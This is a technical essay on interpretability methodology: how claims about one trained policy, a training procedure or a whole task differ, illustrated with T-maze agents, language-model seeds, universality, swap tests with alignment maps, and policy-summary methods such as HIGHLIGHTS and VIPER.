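# When patterns across trained policies justify a claim about the whole task

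## Decisions, policies, training procedures and tasks as things to explain

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic training process sets the weights, so nobody writes down the rules the finished network follows, and researchers have to work them out afterwards. They study particular networks, such as one language model or ten game-playing agents that differ only in the random choices made during training. But they often draw conclusions about how networks in general solve a task, and even a perfect account of one network is not enough evidence for such a conclusion.

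### Agents, policies and training runs

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes it as a cycle in which, at each time step, the agent receives information about the state of its environment, chooses an action, arrives in a new state and collects a reward. Training adjusts the agent to raise the total reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In the simplest case, the policy assigns one action to each state, a = π(s), but it may instead assign a probability to each action in a given state, π(a|s). An episode is one run through the environment from start to end.

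Often the agent cannot see the whole state. It gets a partial reading, called an observation, and has to act on what it has observed and done so far in the episode. The T-maze is a classic small test of this ability. In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001), the agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, where a "road sign" indicates whether the goal lies north or south. It walks down a corridor of N squares and turns at the junction. The correct turn earns a reward of 4, the wrong one earns a reward of -0.1, and either ends the episode. Each observation consists of three binary digits. The agent observes 011 or 110 at the start, depending on the sign, then 101 in the corridor and 010 at the junction. The corridor and the junction look the same whichever way the sign pointed, so the agent has to remember one bit of information for N steps. *Benchmarking Partial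 Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) still includes a T-maze, with a corridor of length ten. In the running example, the road sign is a light that shows left or right.

Bakker's agent used a recurrent neural network, which carries the values of its hidden units, the units between input and output, from one time step to the next. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write the update as hₖ = u(hₖ₋₁, xₖ), where hₖ is the new hidden values, hₖ₋₁ is the old ones, and xₖ is the latest input, which combines the newest observation with the previous action. A recurrent network can store information about the light in h and use it at the junction, but the reward doesn't specify which units should store it.

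The arrangement of units and connections is the network's architecture. A training run is one complete training of a network. It starts from random weights and involves other random choices, such as exploratory moves or the order of the data. A single number, the seed, fixes all this randomness. The training procedure is whatever the researcher holds constant between runs (architecture, algorithm, environment, settings). Bakker performed ten runs for each corridor length and counted a run as a success if the agent turned correctly in over 80% of cases. All ten succeeded for corridors of up to 50 squares, and fewer did for longer ones. A competent model is one whose performance passes a threshold of this sort.

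Researchers who study the inside of a trained network often look for circuits. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, meaning a subset of its parts and connections that together contribute to a particular behaviour. Researchers often test such an account by ablation, in which they remove a part or overwrite its value and see what changes. If a hidden unit stores which light the agent saw in the T-maze, overwriting it halfway down the corridor with the value it takes after the opposite light should make the agent turn the wrong way.

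### Four scopes of explanation

An explanation can be about one decision, one trained policy, the models a training procedure produces, or the task. The same hidden unit can appear in explanations of all four.

| What the explanation is about | Example from the T-maze | How it can fail although the claim above it is true |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | In this episode the agent turned left because unit 7 was high. | |
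| One trained policy | This agent always turns according to unit 7. | In long corridors the agent relies on something else. |
| The models that one training procedure yields | Agents trained this way hold the light in a single hidden unit. | Another seed gives an agent that spreads the light over many units. |
| The task | Every competent agent must hold the light in a hidden unit. | A different architecture gives an agent that stores the light elsewhere. |

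Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2022), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, studied explanations of single decisions and of whole policies, using agents that play the video game Pacman. To explain single decisions they used saliency maps, images that highlight the parts of the screen that influenced a decision. Such maps, they note, don't show how the agent behaves in other contexts. They showed 133 people short summaries of the agents' play, some with the maps and some without, and found that which moments a summary included mattered more than whether it had maps. Anyone who explains a handful of decisions has therefore already judged, perhaps without noticing, which decisions represent the policy, and methods for summarising a policy make that judgement explicit.

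Even if a researcher understands one policy completely, the next seed may produce a different one. In *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022) treat a training procedure as producing a distribution of policies, with each run as one draw. They compared ten agents from each of eight algorithms on three Atari games. They took states from ordinary play, altered them slightly, for instance by removing a shelter in Space Invaders, and recorded which actions each algorithm's ten agents chose. Good scores did not guarantee similar actions. In Space Invaders, Rainbow agents scored well and acted fairly alike, while agents trained with DQN, one of the methods that Rainbow improves on, played competently but acted differently from one another. VSARSA agents acted alike but played badly. These comparisons cover only single moves. Agents that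 choose different moves could still share a higher-level strategy, a possibility that Avery and colleagues consider implausible but did not test.

Language models raise the same problem. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish conclusions about an artifact (one trained network) from conclusions about the procedure that made it. They trained the language model BERT 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data between runs. On most benchmarks, the original BERT, which many earlier studies relied on, scored within the range of the 25 new networks. But it scored higher than all 25 on a test that compares pairs of questions, and lower than all of them on a test of reading comprehension. Small differences in the training set-up may account for part of these gaps, so they can't be attributed to chance alone. Each run took about four and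 a half days on 16 specialised chips, and the computing needed is one reason researchers so often study a single network.

More seeds reduce the uncertainty about a training procedure, but they don't sample every policy that a claim about the task covers. Let πₛ be the policy that the procedure yields from seed s, and let J(π) be the performance of a policy π. A claim about the procedure concerns how πₛ varies with s, while a claim about the task concerns every policy with J(π) ≥ c, where c is the threshold of competence. Some of those policies need a different architecture or a different way of learning, so this procedure would not produce them however many seeds were run.

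Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes the difficulty as a sampling problem. Researchers examine particular language models, each with its own architecture, starting weights and training data, and hope to learn about others. To do so, they would need to specify which population of models they mean, and the field has no clear principles for what makes a sample representative. Scientists who fit models to data face a related confusion. According to *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), it is often unclear whether their explanations concern only the model or also the real-world process behind the data.

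### What "global" means in explainable reinforcement learning

In explainable reinforcement learning, the field that develops explanations of agents' behaviour, a local explanation accounts for one choice of action. A global explanation, in the usage that Saulières reports, describes the agent's whole policy. Huber and colleagues use the terms this way, as do *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and *TREX* (2026). Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a policy, one sequence of interactions between agent and environment, or one action. None of these categories is wider than a policy. Avery and colleagues want explanations that also apply to other agents from the same training procedure, but the standard vocabulary has no separate word for that aim.

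A "global explanation" of one T-maze agent can therefore be complete and correct even if an agent trained from another seed works differently. "Policy-level explanation" is a safer name for an account of one trained policy over all the states it may encounter. A task-level explanation is meant to hold for every competent solver of a task, or for a stated class of them.

### Ten agents that hold the light in a hidden unit

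Suppose a researcher trains ten agents on the T-maze with one procedure and ten seeds, and all ten are competent. The researcher finds in each agent a hidden unit whose value is high after a left light, low after a right light, and constant along the corridor. Overwriting that value reverses the turn. Does the T-maze require such a unit, or does this training procedure merely tend to produce one?

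There is good reason to suspect that the task explains why trained policies retain information about the light. The junction looks the same after either light, so a policy that reacts only to its present observation will turn correctly about half the time. To do better, something has to carry the information down the corridor. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent agents of five architectures on several tasks, including T-mazes. They estimated how much information the agents' hidden values contained about the belief, which is the set of probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the possible states given the episode so far. For the parts of the state that matter to good decisions, this information increased during training, and agents with more of it earned more reward. However, all five architectures learned by the same algorithm, and all were recurrent, so their designers had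 already given them hidden values to use as memory.

A policy can also store a cue outside its network. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, point out that it can use its own pose, and they check the simulated robot's body as well as its network for stored information. In a wide enough corridor, a T-maze agent could keep to the left wall after a left light and turn towards the nearer side at the end. The design of the T-maze in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) prevents this. The player sees the cue in a separate room and, after a delay, arrives at the centre of the maze, so its position cannot record the cue.

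In *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism* (Ziemke and Thieme, 2002), simulated robots pass a light on one side of a corridor and later have to turn towards that side. One part of the control network can change the connection weights of another part during the episode, so the robot can remember the light through a changed link between its sensors and motors, without any unit staying active. Whether such a robot, or an agent that hugs the wall, would count against the claim about hidden units depends on which solvers the claim covers and what it means by holding the light, and results from the ten agents cannot settle either point.

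### Why the answer matters

Avery and colleagues observe that each time developers retrain a system, they draw a new policy from the distribution of policies. In their example of a self-driving car, an explanation tool may infer from one trained system that a stop sign makes the car stop at an intersection. If other runs of the same procedure yield cars that drive on or turn right, the explanation may fail after the next update. A task-level finding would still hold after retraining, even with a different training procedure.

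Small models take less compute to study than large ones, so researchers would like to use them to learn about large ones. Trott tested how far this works for one simple component in Pythia, a family of language models, using nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. He studied attention heads, which route information between positions in a text, and specifically those that attend to the immediately preceding token (a word or piece of a word). Strong attention to the preceding token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps at every size, though it emerged somewhat earlier and became stronger in the larger models. The heads' location in the network varied more. A researcher who had seen only the smallest models could have predicted roughly when the heads would appear in the larger ones and, with less confidence, where. Trott measured only where the heads attend,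 which does not by itself establish what they do for the model.

Whether findings generalise across models matters more directly for safety audits. Barez and colleagues warn that even a complete understanding of one model may not generalise to others if universality holds only weakly. Universality is the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Suppose an auditor inspects a model before release and finds no trace of some dangerous mechanism. The model's successor may differ in size, training data and seed, so the finding carries over only if the mechanism's absence follows from something the two models share.

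## Stating the claim: which models, what counts as the same, how many exceptions

The claim "Networks solve the T-maze by holding the light in a hidden unit" is too loose to test, because a defender could dismiss any exception as atypical or insist that it does much the same thing. To rule out such replies, a researcher has to decide in advance which networks the claim covers, what counts as the same pattern in two of them, and how many exceptions are acceptable.

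### Some models, most models or all of them

Let E(π) mean that the policy π shows the pattern, and let L(π) be its loss, which measures its errors. In the T-maze, the loss can be the share of episodes in which the agent turns the wrong way. A policy is competent if L(π) < ε, which expresses the threshold J(π) ≥ c in terms of errors. Let Π be the class of policies the claim covers.

| Kind of claim | Formula | In the T-maze |
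|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some π in Π has L(π) < ε and E(π). | At least one competent agent holds the light in a single hidden unit. |
| Frequency | P(E(π)) ≥ 1 − δ, for π drawn from the competent models of a training procedure. | At least 90% of the competent agents that this procedure yields do so (δ = 0.1). |
| Necessity | E(π) for every π in Π with L(π) < ε. | No agent can be competent without such a unit. |

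A single agent is enough to prove an existence claim, and it doesn't have to be trained. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied units that respond to curved lines in InceptionV1, an image classifier. To test their account of how these units work, they built a replacement by setting all the weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This shows that the mechanism can detect curves, but not how often training produces it.

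A frequency claim needs a sample of training runs. Even with δ = 0, it doesn't cover solvers in Π that the training procedure never produces. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) programmed six transformers, the type of network behind most language models, by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, …, 10. The other two count, because ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, must include all of them unless there is a duplicate. If every network trained on this task turned out to sort, the handwritten counting networks would still refute the claim that the task requires sorting, but not the claim that trained networks sort.

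If every competent policy in Π shows the pattern, so does every competent model from any procedure whose models all belong to Π. One competent model without the pattern from such a procedure is therefore enough to refute the necessity claim. The necessity claim doesn't guarantee that a competent policy exists. If no policy in Π has a loss below ε, the claim is vacuously true.

A threshold that is too lenient causes the opposite problem. A T-maze agent that ignores the light and turns at random has a loss of about 0.5. With ε = 0.6 it counts as competent, so no claim about memory can hold for every competent agent. Bakker's criterion of over 80% correct turns, which corresponds to ε = 0.2, excludes it.

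When an exception turns up, the researcher can raise δ or narrow Π, for instance to agents in corridors too narrow for their position to record the light. Either change is legitimate, but the new claim fits the known exceptions by construction, so it needs to be tested on models that weren't used to revise it.

### What makes two mechanisms the same

E(π) needs a definition that applies to more than one network. "Unit 7 holds the light" does not, because the numbering of units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping units 7 and 12, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. The same is true of attention heads within a layer, so a list of head numbers describes only one model.

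Trott proposes five axes along which components of different models can correspond, inspired by how neurophysiologists compare cells. Induction heads illustrate most of them. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Maria Lopez", the head makes "Lopez" more likely after the next "Maria".

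Heads that do this job in two models correspond functionally, wherever they are. They correspond in position if both lie in, say, layer 3, or, by a weaker standard, if both lie halfway up networks of different depth. They correspond developmentally if they appear at a similar stage of training, such as after two billion tokens. They correspond relationally if they have similar connections to other components. An induction head works with a head that attends to the previous token, so a researcher can look for that pair in each model. The fifth axis, which Trott calls configurational, is geometric. Heads with the same function might occupy the same region of weight-space, the space whose coordinates are the network's weights. In T-maze agents, the hidden values after a left light and after a right light might form two clusters with the same arrangement in every agent.

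Trott agrees that function is the minimal standard, and probably the only one strictly needed to conclude that two circuits do the same thing. He values the other axes because they reveal differences that function alone would hide, and because agreement on several makes it more credible that two circuits are alike. Which axes matter also depends on how the claim will be used. An auditor who wants to find a known component in next year's model needs its position to carry over, while someone arguing that a task requires memory does not.

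Trott's study of previous-token heads in the Pythia models shows how agreement on one axis can come without agreement on another. He gave the models sentences from ten English stories at 16 checkpoints, which are saved copies of a network from different stages of training. For a sentence of n tokens, he scored each head h by

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where A_h(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to token j. A head that always attends to the preceding token scores 1. Trott then took the highest-scoring head in each model at each checkpoint. A single smooth curve, fitted to all the models with training step as its only input, accounted for 95% of the variation in these top scores (R² = 0.95). Position was less regular. In the smallest models, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or in layer 4, depending on the seed, and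 agreement between sizes was low.

The R² is less impressive than it looks because every model begins with little attention of this kind and ends with a good deal, so any curve that rises at about the right time will capture most of the variation. The fitted curve also places the onset only between 512 and 2,000 steps, nearly a fourfold range, and a claim that the heads appear "at the same time" in all these models should include that range.

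Most developers of large models release one trained network, without other seeds or checkpoints. Trott considers the objection that this makes generalisation too difficult to investigate. He agrees that it is difficult, and adds that even the existing models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because developers built most of them for particular research or commercial purposes. But he argues that a question can matter even if it is hard to answer, and that partial answers are possible. Pythia and OLMo 2, another openly released family, permit controlled comparisons, and a study of position or relations doesn't need checkpoints. This is a good defence of asking the question, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. A researcher with a single copy of a large model can prove that some competent model shows a pattern, but has almost no evidence for estimating δ.

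### From convergent learning to strong and weak universality

Two researchers who both compare networks by function may still reach different answers if one describes function in finer detail than the other. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) was an early study of whether separately trained networks learn the same features. It compared four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. All four reached an accuracy of just under 59%, but their individual units did not all match equally well. Some units in one network had a nearly perfect counterpart in another, with a correlation close to 1, while the best match for other units in the same layer had a correlation of only about 0.3.

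Li and colleagues suggested that the matches might be poor partly because one network uses six units to represent a range of face patterns that another covers with five, leaving one unit without a partner. They concluded that networks share certain subspaces, meaning sets of patterns that a group of units can jointly represent, but not the individual units that span them.

Olah and colleagues' universality hypothesis extends convergent learning from features to circuits. They had found curve detectors in four different architectures, but they called their evidence anecdotal. They also warned against relying on correlation, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs despite being different features. To establish universality, they wanted researchers to characterise features in several layers of several models, then check that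 the same pattern of weights connects those features in each model. If the strongest form of the hypothesis held, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". If the hypothesis were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) extended the idea to language models. Heads in different models may attend to the same positions, but that is only loosely analogous to a shared feature in vision, so the paper also analysed the circuits that determine where the heads attend and what information they pass on.

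Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) introduced the now common division between strong and weak universality in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their results from small networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups supported the weak form but not the strong one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a survey, reached the same conclusion from the wider evidence.

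Barez and colleagues instead define weak universality as convergence in the algorithms or recurring computational patterns that models use, and strong universality as convergence in their internal representations. They find reasonable support for the weak form. Evidence for the strong form comes mostly from measures of how similar two networks' representations are, and recent studies have found such results fragile. Since the definitions differ, a paper that reports "weak universality" should specify whether the term refers to a shared family of circuits or a shared algorithm.

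Finer descriptions generally reveal less agreement. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites an estimate that only 1–5% of neurons are universal across GPT-2 models with different random initialisations. Coarser descriptions can reverse a conclusion. Earlier researchers had concluded that networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, learn disjoint circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that these networks' internal values have equivalent geometry and topology, which would make universality possible.

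### Descriptions too vague to fail

If coarser descriptions produce more agreement, a researcher can always obtain universality by describing less. Sun and Toneva make this precise. They call a network an implementation of a description if the description fits it, and they measure the coarseness of a description A by its interpretive compression,

κ(A) = sup d(F, F′),

the greatest distance d between any two of its implementations F and F′. At one extreme, the description is the network's complete computation and fits only that network, so κ is zero and nothing is universal. At the other, the description is a single box that turns inputs into outputs. It fits every network with the right outputs, whatever happens inside.

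Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each of their six handwritten list-checking transformers, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. The claim that a network decides whether the list is a permutation is true of all of them, but it gives no information about how they do it. The more specific claim that a network sorts the list is true of only 400. Sun and Toneva also compared the networks' internal values, using a similarity measure that ranges from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods but 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the distinction corresponds to a difference inside the networks.

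The method of checking can also make a claim vague. Many researchers test whether a network implements an algorithm by swapping values, as with the hidden unit in the T-maze. They take the part of the hidden values that supposedly stores one of the algorithm's variables and copy it from a run on one input into a run on another. If the output changes as it would in the algorithm, the description passes the test. Because a variable may not be stored in particular units, researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that translates the hidden values into new coordinates, and then swap one or more of those coordinates.

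In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without restrictions on the map, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task passes this test as a description of any network that solves the task. The important assumptions are that the hidden values preserve all information about the input, and that some setting of them produces each possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then compute the variable from the preserved input and choose hidden values that give the desired output, so the match comes from the map rather than from the network's own computation.

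The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone can find it from limited data. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore also trained maps on Pythia models, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. With flexible maps, an algorithm for this task perfectly matched untrained, randomly initialised models. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the hidden values, the match was close to perfect only in a fully trained model.

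In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in their "triviality" arguments against simple theories of when a physical system carries out a computation. If any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, far too many systems count as carrying out a given computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that philosophers had expected causal requirements to block these arguments. The theorem shows that such requirements are not enough if the translation between network and algorithm is unconstrained.

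Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that restricting the map to linear functions helps but is not sufficient either. They imagine a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are", and add one neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. But a linear map can combine it with the direction in the hidden values that controls singular and plural verbs. When a researcher swaps the combined coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman, the verb changes, as if the model used gender to choose it. They found real cases of this kind in trained models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Passing the swap test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description.

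A description is informative only if some networks would not fit it. In defining curve detectors, Olah and colleagues explicitly excluded units that respond to straight lines, sharp corners or whole circles. A description of how networks solve a task should not fit untrained networks, because a pattern they share with trained ones cannot explain what training achieved. It should also exclude some conceivable solver of the task, as "sorts the list" excludes the counting networks.

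Necessity claims need extra care because a true one has no competent exceptions. Such a claim is empty unless a researcher can check E(π) without knowing π's score. "Handles the light appropriately" does not meet this condition, because the only way to check it is to see whether the agent turns correctly. "Has hidden values that differ after the two lights" meets the condition, but many untrained recurrent networks would also have this property.

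The permitted alignment map belongs in the description, and the researcher should fix it before looking at the results. For the T-maze, the simplest choice is to allow no map at all and swap one original unit. That leaves no room for a parasite feature, because the same unit has to differ between the lights and change the turn. The price is that agents which spread the light over many units become exceptions. A general template for the claim would be:

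> Among [a class of policies, or the models from a training procedure] that [meet a threshold of competence], [some, at least a share 1 − δ, or all] have [a pattern], as shown by [a test with a stated alignment map]. Instances in different models count as the same if they agree on [one or more axes]. [A stated result] would be an exception.

With illustrative numbers, a frequency claim about the T-maze then reads:

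> This procedure yields recurrent agents for a corridor of ten squares, and we call an agent competent if it turns correctly in over 80% of episodes. At least 90% of competent agents have a single hidden unit that stores which light the agent saw. To test a unit, we replace its value halfway down the corridor with the value it has there after the opposite light, without using an alignment map. The unit passes if this reverses the turn in at least 95% of episodes. Units that pass count as the same, wherever they are in the network and whenever they appeared in training. A competent agent with no unit that passes would be an exception.

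To turn this into a necessity claim, the researcher would replace "the recurrent agents that this procedure yields" with "all policies" and "at least 90%" with "all". In Ziemke and Thieme's method, an agent remembers a light through changed connection weights. The frequency claim doesn't cover this method, but a competent T-maze agent that used it and had no such unit would refute the necessity claim.

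## From sampled episodes to an account of one policy

A claim about many models has to start from an account of each one. A T-maze agent meets so few situations that a researcher could check almost all of them. Most game-playing agents meet far too many, so researchers record a sample of episodes, explain some of the decisions in it, and generalise to the rest. Their account depends on which states they sampled and how they generalised from them.

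### Picking the moments that matter

A strategy summary is a short video of an agent at selected moments. A random selection tends to be dull. As Huber and colleagues point out, a summary of a self-driving car on an empty highway would reveal little about what the car does when another driver cuts in. They use an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS, which looks for states in which a wrong move would be costly. It relies on the agent's action values. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst action:

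I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Suppose a T-maze agent has seen a left light, and each wasted step costs it 0.1. Its values might look like this:

| | Left | Right | Forward | Back | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last corridor square | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Junction | 4.0 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0.1 |

HIGHLIGHTS would pick the junction. The original version ran 50 simulated episodes and kept the five most important states, each in a clip of 40 consecutive states. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, so that the five clips don't all show nearly the same moment.

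For the Atari version of Pacman, Huber and colleagues replaced the worst action in the formula with the second-best. The game has nine joystick actions, some of which overlap, and two of their three agents rarely chose certain actions, so the values of those actions could be arbitrarily low. With this change, the junction scores no higher than the corridor in the last column of the table, even though a right turn at the junction would lose the whole reward. This is because the second-best action there only wastes a step. Both formulas also depend on the agent's estimates. If an agent has not learned that a state is dangerous, the gap there may be small, and the summary may omit that state.

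### What viewers could infer

For their user study, Huber and colleagues trained three Pacman agents. One was rewarded for the ordinary game score, one only for eating power pills, and one for the score with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Each participant saw five moments per agent, either drawn at random from play or chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without green saliency maps over the video. Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent and described its strategy. They then chose which agent in each pair they would want to play on their behalf.

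| Moments shown | Saliency maps | Score for naming objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.5 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.5 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

People who saw random moments without maps picked the better agent 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Choosing the moments well significantly improved the object scores with or without maps, but it significantly improved the choice of agent only without maps. The maps had no significant effect on either task. Their effects were closest to significance with random moments, where they raised correct choices from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062), and in the written descriptions of strategy that accompanied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries (p = 0.088).

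Viewers of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries more often identified an agent's goals, such as eating power pills, while viewers of saliency maps more often noticed that the agents relied mainly on the area around Pacman. But people without a background in machine learning found the maps hard to interpret. In pilot studies, some thought widely scattered highlighted areas meant that the agent was good and considered a lot of information, when it had not learned what was important.

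Nobody knew how the agents reached their decisions, so the researchers scored the answers largely against the training rewards. An agent rewarded for power pills might find them through a cue no viewer would guess. High scores therefore show that people could identify an agent's goal, but not that they knew how its network produced the behavior.

### Trees and graphs fitted to the policy

A summary leaves the viewer to work out what happens between the clips. Other methods produce a rule that gives an action for every state. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network. The tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. VIPER works as follows:

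1. Run the network for some episodes and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to a growing data set.
3. Draw a training sample from the data set, favouring states where the worst action would lose the most value.
4. Fit a tree to the sample.
5. Run the tree, record the states it visits, and go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

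The weight in step 3 is V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the value of following the network's policy from state s. If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this weight equals I(s) in HIGHLIGHTS. Step 5 is needed because a tree that makes a mistake may enter states that the network never visits, and the tree must be trained on what the network would do there.

With Atari Pong reduced to a few numbers about the ball and paddle, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that matched the network's perfect score. DAGGER, an older method that ignores action values, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that even VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. A large tree is therefore weak evidence that the policy itself is complicated.

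An equal score also doesn't mean that the tree and the network behave alike. *MoËT* (2019) measures reward separately from fidelity, which is how closely the tree reproduces the network's choices. Bastani and colleagues built a simplified Pong in which a tree of 31 nodes played perfectly in tests. They then used a program that checks logical formulas to search all permitted starting states, and it found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, though it may have had others, so anyone who treated the tree as a description of the network would have wrongly concluded that the network had it too.

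Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, summarise a policy as a graph. They start from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and discard those in which the policy would now act differently. They group the remaining states by action. Within each group c, they calculate the importance of every yes-or-no feature f:

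I_f(c) = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states in the group that lack and have the feature, respectively, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of those states. The algorithm splits the group by its most important feature and repeats this until no feature's absolute importance exceeds a chosen limit. Each final group becomes a node, and the arrows show the probability of moving from one node to another.

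Topin and Veloso tested the method on an artificial manufacturing task with 15 items, each of which the agent either has or lacks, giving 2¹⁵ = 32,768 states. The method correctly determined whether a feature mattered in a given state over 93% of the time with data from only 10% of the non-terminal states, and 98.7% of the time with data from 80%. Its predictions of later actions were less reliable. When the environment involved chance, predictions further into the future were less accurate, because each node averages over its states and ignores how the agent got there.

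In the T-maze, that simplification could make the account wrong. If the features describe only the current observation, all corridor squares fall into one node, and the graph predicts left and right turns with equal probability whichever light the agent saw. To avoid this, the researcher has to include the agent's memory in the state, which requires already knowing something about that memory.

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) later added labels to such graphs, showing each node's expected reward and its risk of violating a safety constraint. In a user study, graphs gave people a clearer picture of agents under attack than explanations of single decisions did. The added labels did not make participants noticeably more accurate than a plain graph did, but they helped developers find and repair unsafe behaviour.

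### Sorting thousands of saliency maps

A researcher can also collect many local explanations and look for recurring types. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) do this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, using a method they call spectral relevance analysis. They compute a saliency map for every input, shrink the maps to a common size, and cluster them by similarity. Large gaps in the eigenvalue spectrum computed from these similarities indicate well-separated groups, which a person then inspects.

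They applied the method to an image classifier and found four strategies for recognising horses. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other signs of horse riding. The other two relied on a source tag, a line of text on about a fifth of the horse pictures, one in upright images and the other in wide ones. To check this reading, they edited pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's prediction of "horse", and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

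The researchers had already noticed the tag by inspecting individual maps. In a second classifier, clustering revealed that the network partly recognised aeroplanes by the artificial padding at the edges of the images, which they had missed. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. For both classifiers, the researchers formed a hypothesis from saliency maps, viewed individually or in clusters, and tested it by editing the input. They also clustered maps from agents that play Atari Pinball and Breakout. Clustering may miss a strategy that a network uses on only a handful of inputs, because the group may be too small to notice.

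### States that the episodes leave out

All these methods start from collected data, which for an agent usually means episodes of its own play. If a situation arises in one episode in 1,000, a sample of 50 episodes has a 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, chance of missing it. More episodes would help, but no number of them will show how a policy behaves in states it never enters. For example, episodes of a car that always brakes early provide no evidence about what it would do if it braked late.

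Lapuschkin and colleagues found such a gap in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. After long training, their agents played well but failed to launch a new ball after losing one late in the game. Launching only required pressing the "fire" button, which the agents had learned to do early in training. As they improved, they rarely lost a ball late in the game, so they had little practice at restarting from there. A summary of typical successful play would not have revealed the problem.

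Even when the sample includes the crucial state, an average can obscure its importance. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a row of states in which the best policy moves left and, just before the end, steps down to collect a large reward. An imitator that always moves left differs from the best policy only once in an episode of 100 moves, so its fidelity is 99%, but it misses the reward and earns nothing. Another that always moves right almost never agrees with the best policy, yet it reaches a reward at the other end that is nearly as large.

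They therefore weigh each disagreement by its cost. If π is the original policy, π̂ its imitator and T the length of an episode, then

J(π) − J(π̂) = T · E[V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s))],

where J is the expected total reward, V and Q are the values under π, and the average runs over the states that the imitator visits. This is the right measure for someone who wants a safe replacement for the network. As a measure of explanation it is incomplete, because two equally good actions count as the same. An account that predicts a detour to the left when the agent always goes right would lose nothing by this measure, but it would still be wrong about the agent.

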